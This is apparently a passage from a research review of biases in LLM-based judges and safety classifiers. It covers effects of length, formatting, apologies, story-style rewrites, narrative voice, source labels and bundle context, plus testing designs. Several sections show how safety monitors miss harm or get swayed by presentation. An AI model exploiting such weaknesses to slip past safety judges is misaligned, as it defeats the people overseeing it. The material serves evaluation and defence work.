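Neither answer was better in Soumik's formatting pairs, but in most real comparisons one is, and a bias does harm when it leads the judge to choose the worse answer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, and they ran it on 18 judges, including seven reward models.

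For each bias, the researchers drew 500 pairs of answers from a collection in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. To test length, formatting and tone, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. In the test of confident tone, for instance, the worse answer might gain the word "undoubtedly". They kept only the rewritten pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer people had marked as better.

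They measure the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite. The table lists this share for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
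| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Length and formatting caused more errors than tone in all four recent general-purpose models at the top of the table. Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to grade text, did far worse than any of them. Its result for confident tone is particularly bad, because a judge of accuracy has more reason to reject a wrong claim when it is stated more firmly.

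Accuracy on ordinary pairs was a poor predictor of robustness. Two reward models chose the better of the original answers about 83% of the time, but averaged over the applicable biases, one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%. The more robust model was Skywork V2 Llama 8B, although it belongs to the series in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spacing.

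The percentages in the table overstate the effect of the features, at least for the strongest judges, because they count only changes from right to wrong. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs, but it also went from wrong to right on 291. Its accuracy therefore fell by only about 2 percentage points over 4,504 pairs, although it lost 10.2% of its correct verdicts. The changes from wrong to right must have another cause, such as noise or side effects of the rewriting. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

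The filter probably works in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues used it to remove pairs in which rewriting had changed which answer was better, and it removed 42% of the length pairs. But Soumik measured a preference for length and formatting in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used as the filter. It would also have rejected pairs in which the added feature misled it, and those are the pairs most likely to mislead other judges.

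### Features behind disagreements with people

Both studies started from biases that researchers already suspected. *Auditing the Judge*, which researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University published in November 2026, started from disagreements between judges and people. Their framework, HUB-J, searches the disagreements for features that might explain them. It then takes cases where the judge and people agreed, changes one feature of the text, and records whether the judge's decision changes.

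The news site EconoTimes, in *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, reported that the search drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. It gave these average reversal rates:

- comprehensive-list format: 28.6%
- focus on implementation: 19.6%
- professional tone: 15.4%
- technical jargon: 8.3%
- narrative structure: 7.9%

The average over the five features is 16%. The article's summary line instead gives 28.6%, which is the figure for lists alone. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its decisions when answers became comprehensive lists. In a separate test on cases held back from the search, it reversed 36.6% of its decisions when their length changed.

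The ranking of the features fits the other evidence, since list formatting and length had large effects and a professional tone had a smaller one. The size of the effects is harder to interpret because turning an answer into a comprehensive list, or focusing it on implementation, can change its content as well as its presentation. EconoTimes also didn't report how often reversals occur without any rewriting, so some of them may have been noise.

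### Why the estimates differ

GPT-4o had almost no overall preference for markdown or length in Soumik's tests, but more than a third of its decisions reversed in the corresponding HUB-J tests. Both results can be right because a reversal rate counts changes in either direction, while opposite changes cancel out in a signed bias. GPT-4o's preferences on factual questions and creative writing did run in opposite directions.

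The gap in quality between the two answers matters at least as much. Suppose a judge scores content out of 10 and adds half a point for bullet points. When two answers have the same content, the one with bullet points always wins, so the signed bias is +1. When the worse answer has the bullet points, they change the verdict only if the better answer leads by less than half a point. If one pair in ten is that close, the same half-point bonus changes only 10% of the verdicts from right to wrong.

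This probably explains much of the difference between Soumik's formatting figures, which reach +0.76, and those from JudgeBiasBench, where the four recent general-purpose models lost 12% to 22% of their correct verdicts. Soumik's test is the better guide to comparisons between models of similar quality, where many pairs are nearly tied and formatting could decide the ranking. JudgeBiasBench is more relevant to whether a judge will still choose an answer that is clearly better.

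The prompt also changes the result. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict, its length bias rose from −0.04 to +0.26. An estimate therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and kind of text. A company can use published figures to decide which features to test, but it needs to measure how much those features affect its own judge.

### Apologetic wording in safety ratings

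Formatting and politeness should not affect a safety rating if the harmful content is still there. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether this holds for 11 judges from five model families. Specialists in safety annotation wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexually explicit content. Various models answered them, producing 2,303 pairs of answers, and the judges had to pick the safer answer in each pair.

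The researchers altered answers in four ways. They added an apology at the start, an invented source, or a closing offer of further help, or they had a model reword the answer at greater length. In the first of two tests, the judge compared an answer with its altered copy, so the correct verdict was a tie. In the second, the judge compared answers from two models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed after they altered all its answers. They ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

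The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges, in percentage points. A positive number means the judge rated the altered answers as safer.

| Alteration | Near-identical answers | Answers from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Invented source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

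The apology had the largest effect in both tests. Among near-identical answers, nine of the 11 judges rated the apologetic version as safer more often than the original. GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points (98 in the paper's abstract). When the answers came from two different models, GPT-4 Turbo's shift was only 15 points, though still the largest of any judge. The drop is consistent with the apology adding a modest bonus, which decides the verdict when the answers are otherwise alike but usually matters less than real differences in safety.

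A shift of 15 points is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar safety. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, however, because the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. Models mostly apologise when they refuse a request, and those answers really are safe. This may also be how judges come to associate apologies with safety.

Longer wording had little effect when the answers came from two models, and several judges tended to choose the shorter answer in the near-identical pairs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found a stronger preference for length because their longer answers may also have differed in quality. The judges' task also differed from the one in earlier studies. They were assessing safety, and extra detail can make an answer more helpful without making it safer.

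Neither a judge's size nor its agreement with people predicted how well it would resist these changes. Command R Plus had almost no preference for or against the apology, while the smaller Command R, from the same company, strongly disfavoured it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both strongly favoured it. Agreement with people can be misleading because safe answers in a test set often contain apologies. A judge that responded only to the apology would often agree with the human labels, but would fail when a harmful answer contained one.

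All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to newer models. In *Style Over Substance* (September 2026, not Wu and Aji's paper of the same title), Zhou, Ye and colleagues found that framing affects some judges in current use but has little effect on others.

### Storytelling and missed harms

A comparison between two answers can't show whether a judge would classify a harmful one as safe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open models that classify single replies as safe or unsafe. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful according to the majority of three human annotators, and had a language model rewrite each one three times: as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story. They then had people label the rewritten replies without seeing the originals. The new labels matched the old for at least 99% of the replies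 in each style, which is good evidence that the rewriting hadn't changed whether the replies were harmful.

The judges were less consistent than the people. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge marked as safe.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News tone | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
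| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

When replies were written as stories, the HarmBench judge caught 64% of the harmful ones, down from 88%. It also raised fewer false alarms on safe replies. Overall, it marked 16 more of the 100 replies as safe, which suggests that the style pushed its verdicts towards "safe" whatever the content. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way, with three more false alarms and one fewer missed harm.

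With 50 harmful replies, some of these changes may be due to chance. The HarmBench judge missed 12 more harmful replies in the story style, which is unlikely to be chance unless many other verdicts changed in the opposite direction. WildGuard missed five more, which would give a p-value of about 0.06 on an exact McNemar test even if no verdicts changed in the opposite direction. Eiras and colleagues set the temperature to zero and reported no repeat runs, so it is unknown how much the verdicts vary between identical runs.

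Bulleted lists hardly changed the results for any of the four judges, although they strongly affect quality ratings. The effect of a style can therefore depend on what is being rated. The story style's effect is more serious for safety work, because a missed harm can turn a fail into a pass.

### Whether explanations reveal the influence

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether judges' explanations mention an irrelevant cue that has changed their verdict. If they did, testers could find presentation effects by reading the explanations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to general questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt labelled each text with either its source, such as a human expert or a language model, or its date, 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

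Date labels had the largest effect. On the general questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a bias of 30 percentage points towards the newer label. An answer labelled "expert" had an 18-point advantage over one labelled "unknown source".

None of the about 3,400 explanations across all the conditions mentioned the labels as a reason. They referred to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. In many cases this was probably accurate, because most verdicts would have been the same with the labels swapped. But in the date test with GPT-4o, the swap changed the outcome of at least 30 of the 100 pairs, so the explanations for those pairs left out something that had affected the result.

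The prompt may partly explain the omission. On the general questions, it told the judges to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen answer was better, which encourages an explanation in those terms. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a later study of controlled cues, also found that judges often rely on reasons they don't acknowledge. But Ye and colleagues found that judges did mention fake references.

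Formatting, length and tone are part of the answer itself, unlike labels about its author or date. A judge's explanation may therefore show their influence, for example by praising a clear layout or a thorough answer. But "clear" could refer to the reasoning or the bullet points, and "thorough" to the content or the length. To find out which, a tester still has to change the presentation and see whether the verdict changes.

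## Narrative voice

Retelling an incident in the third person can change a language model's verdict on who was at fault. In the largest study, about a quarter of verdicts changed when the viewpoint did, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. But the judges also received new instructions and new verdict labels for the retold versions, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the voice. A judge may also have good reason to respond to voice, because someone describing their own dispute is not a neutral source.

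### One incident told twice

Each row of this invented example is one fact, and each column read downwards is a complete version of the story.

| Fact | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | I lent my brother my car for the weekend. | A car owner lent their brother the car for the weekend. |
| Warning | I told him I had to drive to work at six on Monday. | The owner told him about having to drive to work at six on Monday. |
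| Return | He brought it back on Sunday night with an empty tank. | The brother brought it back on Sunday night with an empty tank. |
| Result | I was late for work. | The owner was late for work. |
| Response | I told him he couldn't borrow it again. | The owner told him he couldn't borrow it again. |
| Question | Am I at fault? | Is the owner at fault? |

The third-person version uses "a car owner" instead of a name because a name could suggest the owner's sex or nationality, which would be new information. Both versions give the same five facts, but in the first they all come from a party to the dispute, and in the second they come from an unnamed narrator who may be neutral.

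In both versions the judge is an outsider, but some studies change the model's role. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), two models shifted blame onto the other party when told to imagine being the narrator, and onto the narrator when told to imagine being the opponent. *ABHBench* (2026) cast models as an android in the scene and found that their choices differed from those they made under third-person prompts, in a direction that varied by model. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found that models were generally easier to steer towards a given value when the question was about a third party. These effects come from the role the model is given, so they could occur even in a judge unaffected by narrative voice.

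### Everyday moral dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11 altered versions of each:

- three with surface edits, such as an added sentence about the weather
- six with persuasive cues, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing"
- two with a changed viewpoint, one labelled first person and one third person

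Four judges then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The table shows how often a judge's verdict differed from its usual one on the original post.

| Judge | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
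| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Changes of viewpoint exceeded the noise floor by a wide margin for every judge, even though it counts any disagreement among three identical runs.

The two people who audited 100 of the altered posts agreed that the core conflict had survived in all of them. They agreed less about unintended changes, which one flagged in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their 75% agreement implies that they had only one flagged post in common. If the sample covered the 11 edits evenly, only about 18 of its posts had a changed viewpoint.

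A bigger problem is that the original posts were already in the first person. The "first-person" version kept that voice but removed references to Reddit and replaced the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?" The judges' instructions and verdict labels changed to match. This version changed 21.3% of verdicts, while the third-person version, which had similar new labels, changed 27.3%.

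A better test of voice would compare the two rewritten versions with each other, but the study doesn't report how often their verdicts differ. If one version differs from the original on 21.3% of verdicts and the other on 27.3%, they must differ from each other on at least 6%, which would be within the noise, and could differ on as many as 48.6%.

The direction of the changes is clearer. Across both viewpoint versions, 1,852 verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, alone or with the other party, and 1,254 went the other way, a net shift of about 2.6 percentage points towards blame. The other 45% of changes did not affect whether the narrator was blamed, for example when a verdict against the other party became a verdict against no one. So about 13% of verdicts switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, roughly half the overall rate of change.

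The judges' explanations also used more confident language for third-person versions, but the difference was less than one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, per thousand words.

### Why unclear cases change most

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. The rate was 29.8% for verdicts that blamed only the narrator, 50.6% for those that blamed both sides and 54.0% for those that blamed neither. The exact figures are doubtful because they conflict with the overall flip rate of 12.4% that the study reports. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the originals, so the separate rates imply an overall rate of at least 18%.

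The order of the categories is more believable because it fits a separate test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each judge 15 times on 200 of the original posts and measured how much its verdicts varied. When the verdicts were almost unanimous, an edit had a predicted 15% to 25% chance of changing the verdict, compared with 35% to 55% when they varied widely. Some of this difference arises because a judge that gives different verdicts on identical runs will also sometimes change its verdict after an edit that has no effect. But a small effect from an edit is also more likely to change the verdict of a judge that is close to undecided.

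A small change in wording can be enough to sway the judges. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator tried to talk her out of it. The original post ended by asking whether the narrator had been wrong to question her decision, and three of the four judges blamed no one. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced that question, three judges switched to blaming the narrator, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the behaviour "paternalistic".

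The self-justification edit was meant to help the narrator, but across all the posts it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the judges treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Another explanation is that the edit also removed signs of doubt or remorse. In one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", and a judge could reasonably assign more blame without knowing how the narrator felt afterwards. Testing the effect of self-justification alone would require adding the sentence without changing the rest of the post.

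### Changing the task format

The study also changed how it asked for a verdict while keeping the posts the same. In the main format, the judge gave its verdict and then an explanation. A second format reversed that order, and a third moved the instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put standing instructions. On 100 unaltered posts, any two of these formats produced different verdicts 22% to 28% of the time.

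Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the task format matters more than any change to the story, but the samples weren't comparable. For the format test, they chose equal numbers of posts from the four blame categories, based on GPT-4.1's verdicts, so only a quarter came from the most stable category. That category supplied more than half of the verdicts in the main test. A sample with more unclear cases would have a higher flip rate even if the format had no more influence than the viewpoint.

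A fourth format gave the judge only the post, with no instructions. A language model then sorted the free-form replies into the same categories, and 51% to 55% of verdicts differed from those in the structured formats. Verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% in the main format to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict. The sorting also added errors, matching two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of a validation sample. It was much more accurate on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator.

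Among the models compared here, all now old, those that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 69.2% of the time with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1 did so 61.3% of the time, against 58.6% for DeepSeek V3, the model it was built on. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but the two differ in more than their reasoning.

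### Emotions and unclear motives

Viewpoint could also matter when models judge how someone felt. *Too Categorical to be Human* asked eight models and 72 people to rate imagined situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. The main test used the second person, as in "Imagine that you recently…". When the researchers put the situations in the third person, the models rated negative situations somewhat more mildly. Most of the change came from a few models, and the overall pattern of similarities between emotions stayed the same.

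People show a similar difference. For *CAREBench* (2026), people rated the emotions in events from their own lives, and five observers rated each story in a subset of 500. The observers reported slightly weaker negative emotions and chose fewer emotion labels than the people who had lived the events. A model that gives milder ratings in the third person may therefore be reproducing a human pattern. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) had earlier proposed that GPT-4 judges emotions as an observer would.

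In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at situations with too little evidence for a firm conclusion, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. Three models each answered 12 first-person and 12 third-person questions, for 72 replies. The models built on the teller's interpretation in 36% of the first-person replies and 19% of the third-person ones. They replaced it with a different but equally definite interpretation in 8% and 17%, respectively.

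The gap between 36% and 19% is weak evidence for an effect of voice, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. One author also did all the coding, and the first-person and third-person questions described similar but not identical situations. The more reliable finding is that the models rarely left the matter open from either viewpoint, doing so in only 9 of the 72 replies.

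Labelling how a reply treats the person telling the story can also confuse the reply's tone with its verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite critical comments on posts from the same Reddit forum so that they engaged more openly with the poster's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy, meaning undue deference to the user. A test of narrative voice should therefore compare verdicts and measure warmth separately.

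### Sympathetic parties in legal cases

In two legal experiments, models largely ignored personal details that might have swayed them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Some judges had read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while others had read about one who mocked the court and showed no remorse. The legal question was the same, but the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction about 35 percentage points more often. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o's decisions did not differ significantly between the two defendants, and it mostly followed the precedent it was given.

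Newer models were less consistent. Posner and Saran tested four that could read all the documents in full, each at two temperature settings. Sympathy made a difference in four of the eight tests, and in one of those the sympathetic defendant did worse. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o had missed subtle cues because it worked from summaries. But the personal details appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

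The second experiment, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), asked which state's law applied in a dispute over damages from a car accident. The more sympathetic party might be a paramedic and the less sympathetic one a drug dealer. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, compared with 52% for 61 human judges, although one of the two legal tests arguably left room for discretion. Sympathy did not sway any of the eight models or the human judges. The contrast between people who are swayed and models that are not therefore rests on the war-crimes case, which had 31 judges.

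These results don't conflict with the moral-dilemma study. Making a party more sympathetic means adding facts about that person, while changing the voice changes only who tells the facts. The judge in the legal cases also read arguments from both sides and had a legal rule to apply, whereas a Reddit post gives one side and no rule settles who was at fault. A judge could therefore ignore a defendant's remorse in a legal case and still respond to who is telling the story in a private dispute.

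### Whether voice is evidence

Voice may be more than presentation, because narrators choose which facts to include and tend to choose those that favour them. A careful reader may therefore discount a first-person account.

The same applies when a safety judge reads an AI agent's report on its own work. "I deleted the log files because they were full" gives the agent's explanation, while "The agent deleted the log files because they were full" appears to confirm it. Suppose the judge clears the agent only if the files were at least 80% likely to be full. If it estimates that chance at 70% from the agent's account and 90% from an independent observer's, it can reasonably give different verdicts.

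When a model rewrites a first-person account in the third person, it adds no independent observation. The rewrite keeps the same selection of facts but removes the sign that they came from an interested party. A judge that trusts the rewrite more has been misled, and its verdict on the first-person version may be the better one.

Discounting also predicts that blame should fall in the third person, because judges who trust a neutral narrator more should give more weight to facts that favour the main person. In the moral-dilemma study, blame instead rose slightly when the viewpoint changed. Yuan and colleagues found more agreement with first-person tellers, also the opposite of the prediction. Neither result is decisive, since the change of viewpoint in the first came with new labels and the second could be chance, but they give little support to the idea that careful discounting explains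 the changes. The finding that self-justification backfires fits that idea better.

Some test designs can separate reasonable discounting from bias. The simplest is to name the source in both versions. "The agent deleted the log files and said that they were full" is in the third person but still presents the explanation as the agent's claim. A tester can also tell the judge that both parties accept the facts, as in the war-crimes case, so that the judge has much less reason to distrust the narrator.

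One can test whether a verdict depends on the user telling the story by retelling the case in the third person and comparing the two verdicts. The comparison doesn't show whether the judge is discounting the user's account or favouring the user.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with that problem by always showing the judge both sides. For each of 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner, the researchers wrote two accounts of the same facts, one from each party's point of view. They labelled one account "me" and the other "them", then swapped the labels, and showed the accounts in both orders. Both accounts are one-sided, so the judge can discount both. If it favours whichever is labelled "me", the label has changed its verdict without adding any evidence about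 the dispute.

Giving the judge each party's account separately can expose a contradiction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which models affirmed both conflicting accounts in nearly half of the cases from the same forum. In each of those cases, at least one verdict about who was at fault must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

If a judge's verdict changes between the first-person and third-person versions of an account, that change also doesn't show which version leads to more errors. To find out, a tester needs cases where the correct verdict is known independently of either version, such as agents' reports on actions that the system also logged.

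## What is shown together, and how the question is asked

A judge can give the same report different scores when something else in the prompt changes. Researchers need to test separately the effects of which other items the judge sees, their order, how many criteria it scores at once, and whether it rates items one at a time or compares them. The wording of the question and the answer scale also matter. Researchers have measured the effects of order, wording and scale fairly well, but the effect of neighbouring items much less well.

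### One report in different company

Suppose a judge scores reports from 0 to 10, the pass mark is 7, and one report gets these invented scores:

| What the judge sees | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 7.0 | Pass |
| The report among four strong reports | 6.2 | Fail |
| The report among four weak reports | 7.6 | Pass |

If the pass mark represents a fixed standard, the 1.4-point gap between the two bundles is error. A company that scored all of a good model's reports together would fail some that it would have passed alongside weaker ones. In a safety test, the same contrast could lead a judge to miss a harmful reply, because partial instructions for an attack may look mild beside four sets of full instructions.

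A tester can isolate each bundle effect by changing one thing at a time:

- Companions: keep the report in the same position and replace the other four.
- Order: keep the same five reports and shuffle them.
- Number of criteria: ask about accuracy alone, then about accuracy, clarity and completeness in one prompt.
- Comparison: show the same five reports twice, and ask first for five separate scores and then for a ranking.

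### Evidence on irrelevant alternatives

The closest well-studied question, from the theory of choice, is whether an unrelated third option can reverse someone's preference for A over B. The condition that it should not is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models on sets of three answers to the same prompt. They replaced one answer and checked whether the preference between the other two reversed. When the replaced answer came last, the preference reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When it came first, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. The researchers don't report how often the preference reverses when the input stays the same, so some of these reversals may be noise.

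*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) is a pre-registered test of Jev, a model that sorts texts into categories. Every option added to the list of categories shifted the odds between the correct category and its rival. The top choice changed on 5–6% of items with most added options and on 15% with a clone. On contested items, the rates were 14–16% and 31%.

With Jev, a decoy that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer, which helped the correct one. This is the opposite of the classic attraction effect, in which a decoy makes the option it resembles look better. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had earlier reported that decoys affect models' choices between job candidates.

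An earlier score shown in the prompt can also sway the judge's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that such scores compromise a judge's independence. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tries to use this sensitivity to steady the judge's scale by adding one scored example to the prompt.

Little evidence covers the situation in the invented example, where a judge scores the same text alongside strong texts and alongside weak ones. Choosing a category or a job candidate is a different task from scoring quality, and the Llama 3 models are old. The existing studies give good reason to test for a contrast effect, but no reliable estimate of its size.

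### Randomising the bundle

Suppose the company with 300 reports now has its judge score them in bundles of five. It can measure the effects of bundle and position as follows:

1. Divide the reports at random into five groups of 60.
2. Build 60 bundles, each with one randomly drawn report from every group. Put the first group's report first, the second group's second, and so on.
3. Do this for five rounds, with new random bundles each time, and move every group along by one position per round.
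4. Run the judge twice on each bundle without changing anything.

Every report then appears once in each position, mostly with new companions. The company makes 600 calls to the judge and collects 3,000 scores. A standard statistical model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + report effect + bundle effect + position effect + repeat error

The report effect is how far a report scores above or below average across all its bundles. The bundle effect is a shift shared by all five reports in a bundle, and the position effect is a shift shared by all reports in the same place. The repeat error is estimated from the identical runs, and its variance is half the average squared difference between the two scores. A bundle may also affect one report but not the others in it. That would appear as a leftover difference that recurs in both runs, and the example below assumes it is negligible.

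The variances in the table are invented. The variance between reports, set at 1.00, represents the differences in quality that the company wants to measure. The columns compare three ways of scoring a report.

| Source of error | One bundle, one run | One bundle, five runs | Five bundles, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Position | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Repeat error | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
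| Total error variance | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation, in points | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Running the same bundle five times barely helps, because it reduces only the error from variation between repeat runs. Using five different bundles also reduces the error from the choice of bundle, and the position effects cancel because the report appears in each position once.

The difference matters near the pass mark. A report whose average over all possible bundles is 7.4 should pass. If the errors follow a bell curve, it has a 26% chance of failing on a single score, 24% on the average of five identical runs, and 6% on the average from five different bundles.

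The same reasoning applies to any condition a tester could have chosen differently, such as the wording of the instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a judge that never varied for a given wording. Its reliability across wordings averaged only 0.865 out of 1.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, separates errors that reorder the items from errors that move all the scores up or down. Both kinds can change which reports reach a pass mark, but only the first affects their ranking. For example, adding half a point to every report's score leaves the ranking intact but can change how many pass.

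Random bundles will seldom put a report among four very strong ones. If that could happen in practice, the company should also build some bundles deliberately, using scores from reports rated alone to choose strong and weak reports to show alongside the one being tested.

### Rating people singly and ranking them together

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether the format of the question changes how models treat people with different names. Like layout or tone, a name is irrelevant to how much help someone needs. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education and combined them with names that suggest race and gender. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in bundles, and divided $10,000 among the people in a bundle.

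The models rated minority claimants higher than White claimants, by 0.09 points for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. When the models ranked claimants, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, with an interval that just included zero, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants. The direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and all the effects were small.

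The contents of the bundle also mattered. When the appeals in a bundle differed only in names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. When each name came with a different story, equal splits by race almost disappeared, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk balanced the pairing of names and stories across bundles, so the stories should not favour any group overall. But the $121 figure averages the size of gaps in either direction, so chance differences add to it instead of cancelling out.

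In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) tested whether the reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models. Their main test, fixed in advance, had 36 contrasts covering four groups, three domains and three formats (a rating, a yes/no decision and a ranking). None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

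In hiring, Black applicants had a rating advantage of 0.047 points, about half the 0.09 that Lukk found in aid. The uncorrected interval for hiring ran from 0.002 to 0.092. The lending result was similar, at 0.045, and the triage result was close to zero. A small rating advantage therefore remains plausible, even though it failed the corrected test.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results on ranking are less decisive. With extra data, they ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions in hiring, which is smaller than the 0.067 penalty in Lukk. But their bound compares Black and White applicants, while Lukk's figure was for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, their test could not reliably detect a penalty of that size. The models could also give tied ranks, which Lukk's format did not allow, and part of the original reversal may have come from forcing the models to rank without ties.

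*FairFund-Bench* is evidence that, for one set of aid appeals, the format can change the direction of a small measured bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* gives reason not to treat that reversal as a general property of language models. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's appeals on their own five models, both effects pointed the same way as before, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the rerun doesn't overturn the original result. Neither study isolates the effect of comparison, because the models rated applications one at a time and ranked them in bundles, which changed both the type of answer and whether other applications were shown.

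The later study used two checks that would be useful in any test of bundles. First, it included placebo bundles, which contained different applications under names from the same group, so any "group" difference in them had to be a false positive. Second, Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to some rankings. Their analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

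They also caught a mistake in their own randomisation. In a side test with reworded instructions, the schedule had given Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. As a result, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one wording. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the effect of the wording to 0.01 points. A tester should therefore check that each group, position and bundle type received items of similar quality, even when a program made the assignments.

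Being shown first among four candidates also had a measurable effect on a candidate, raising its rank by 0.11 positions on average. In standard deviations, this is about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error.

### Several criteria in one prompt

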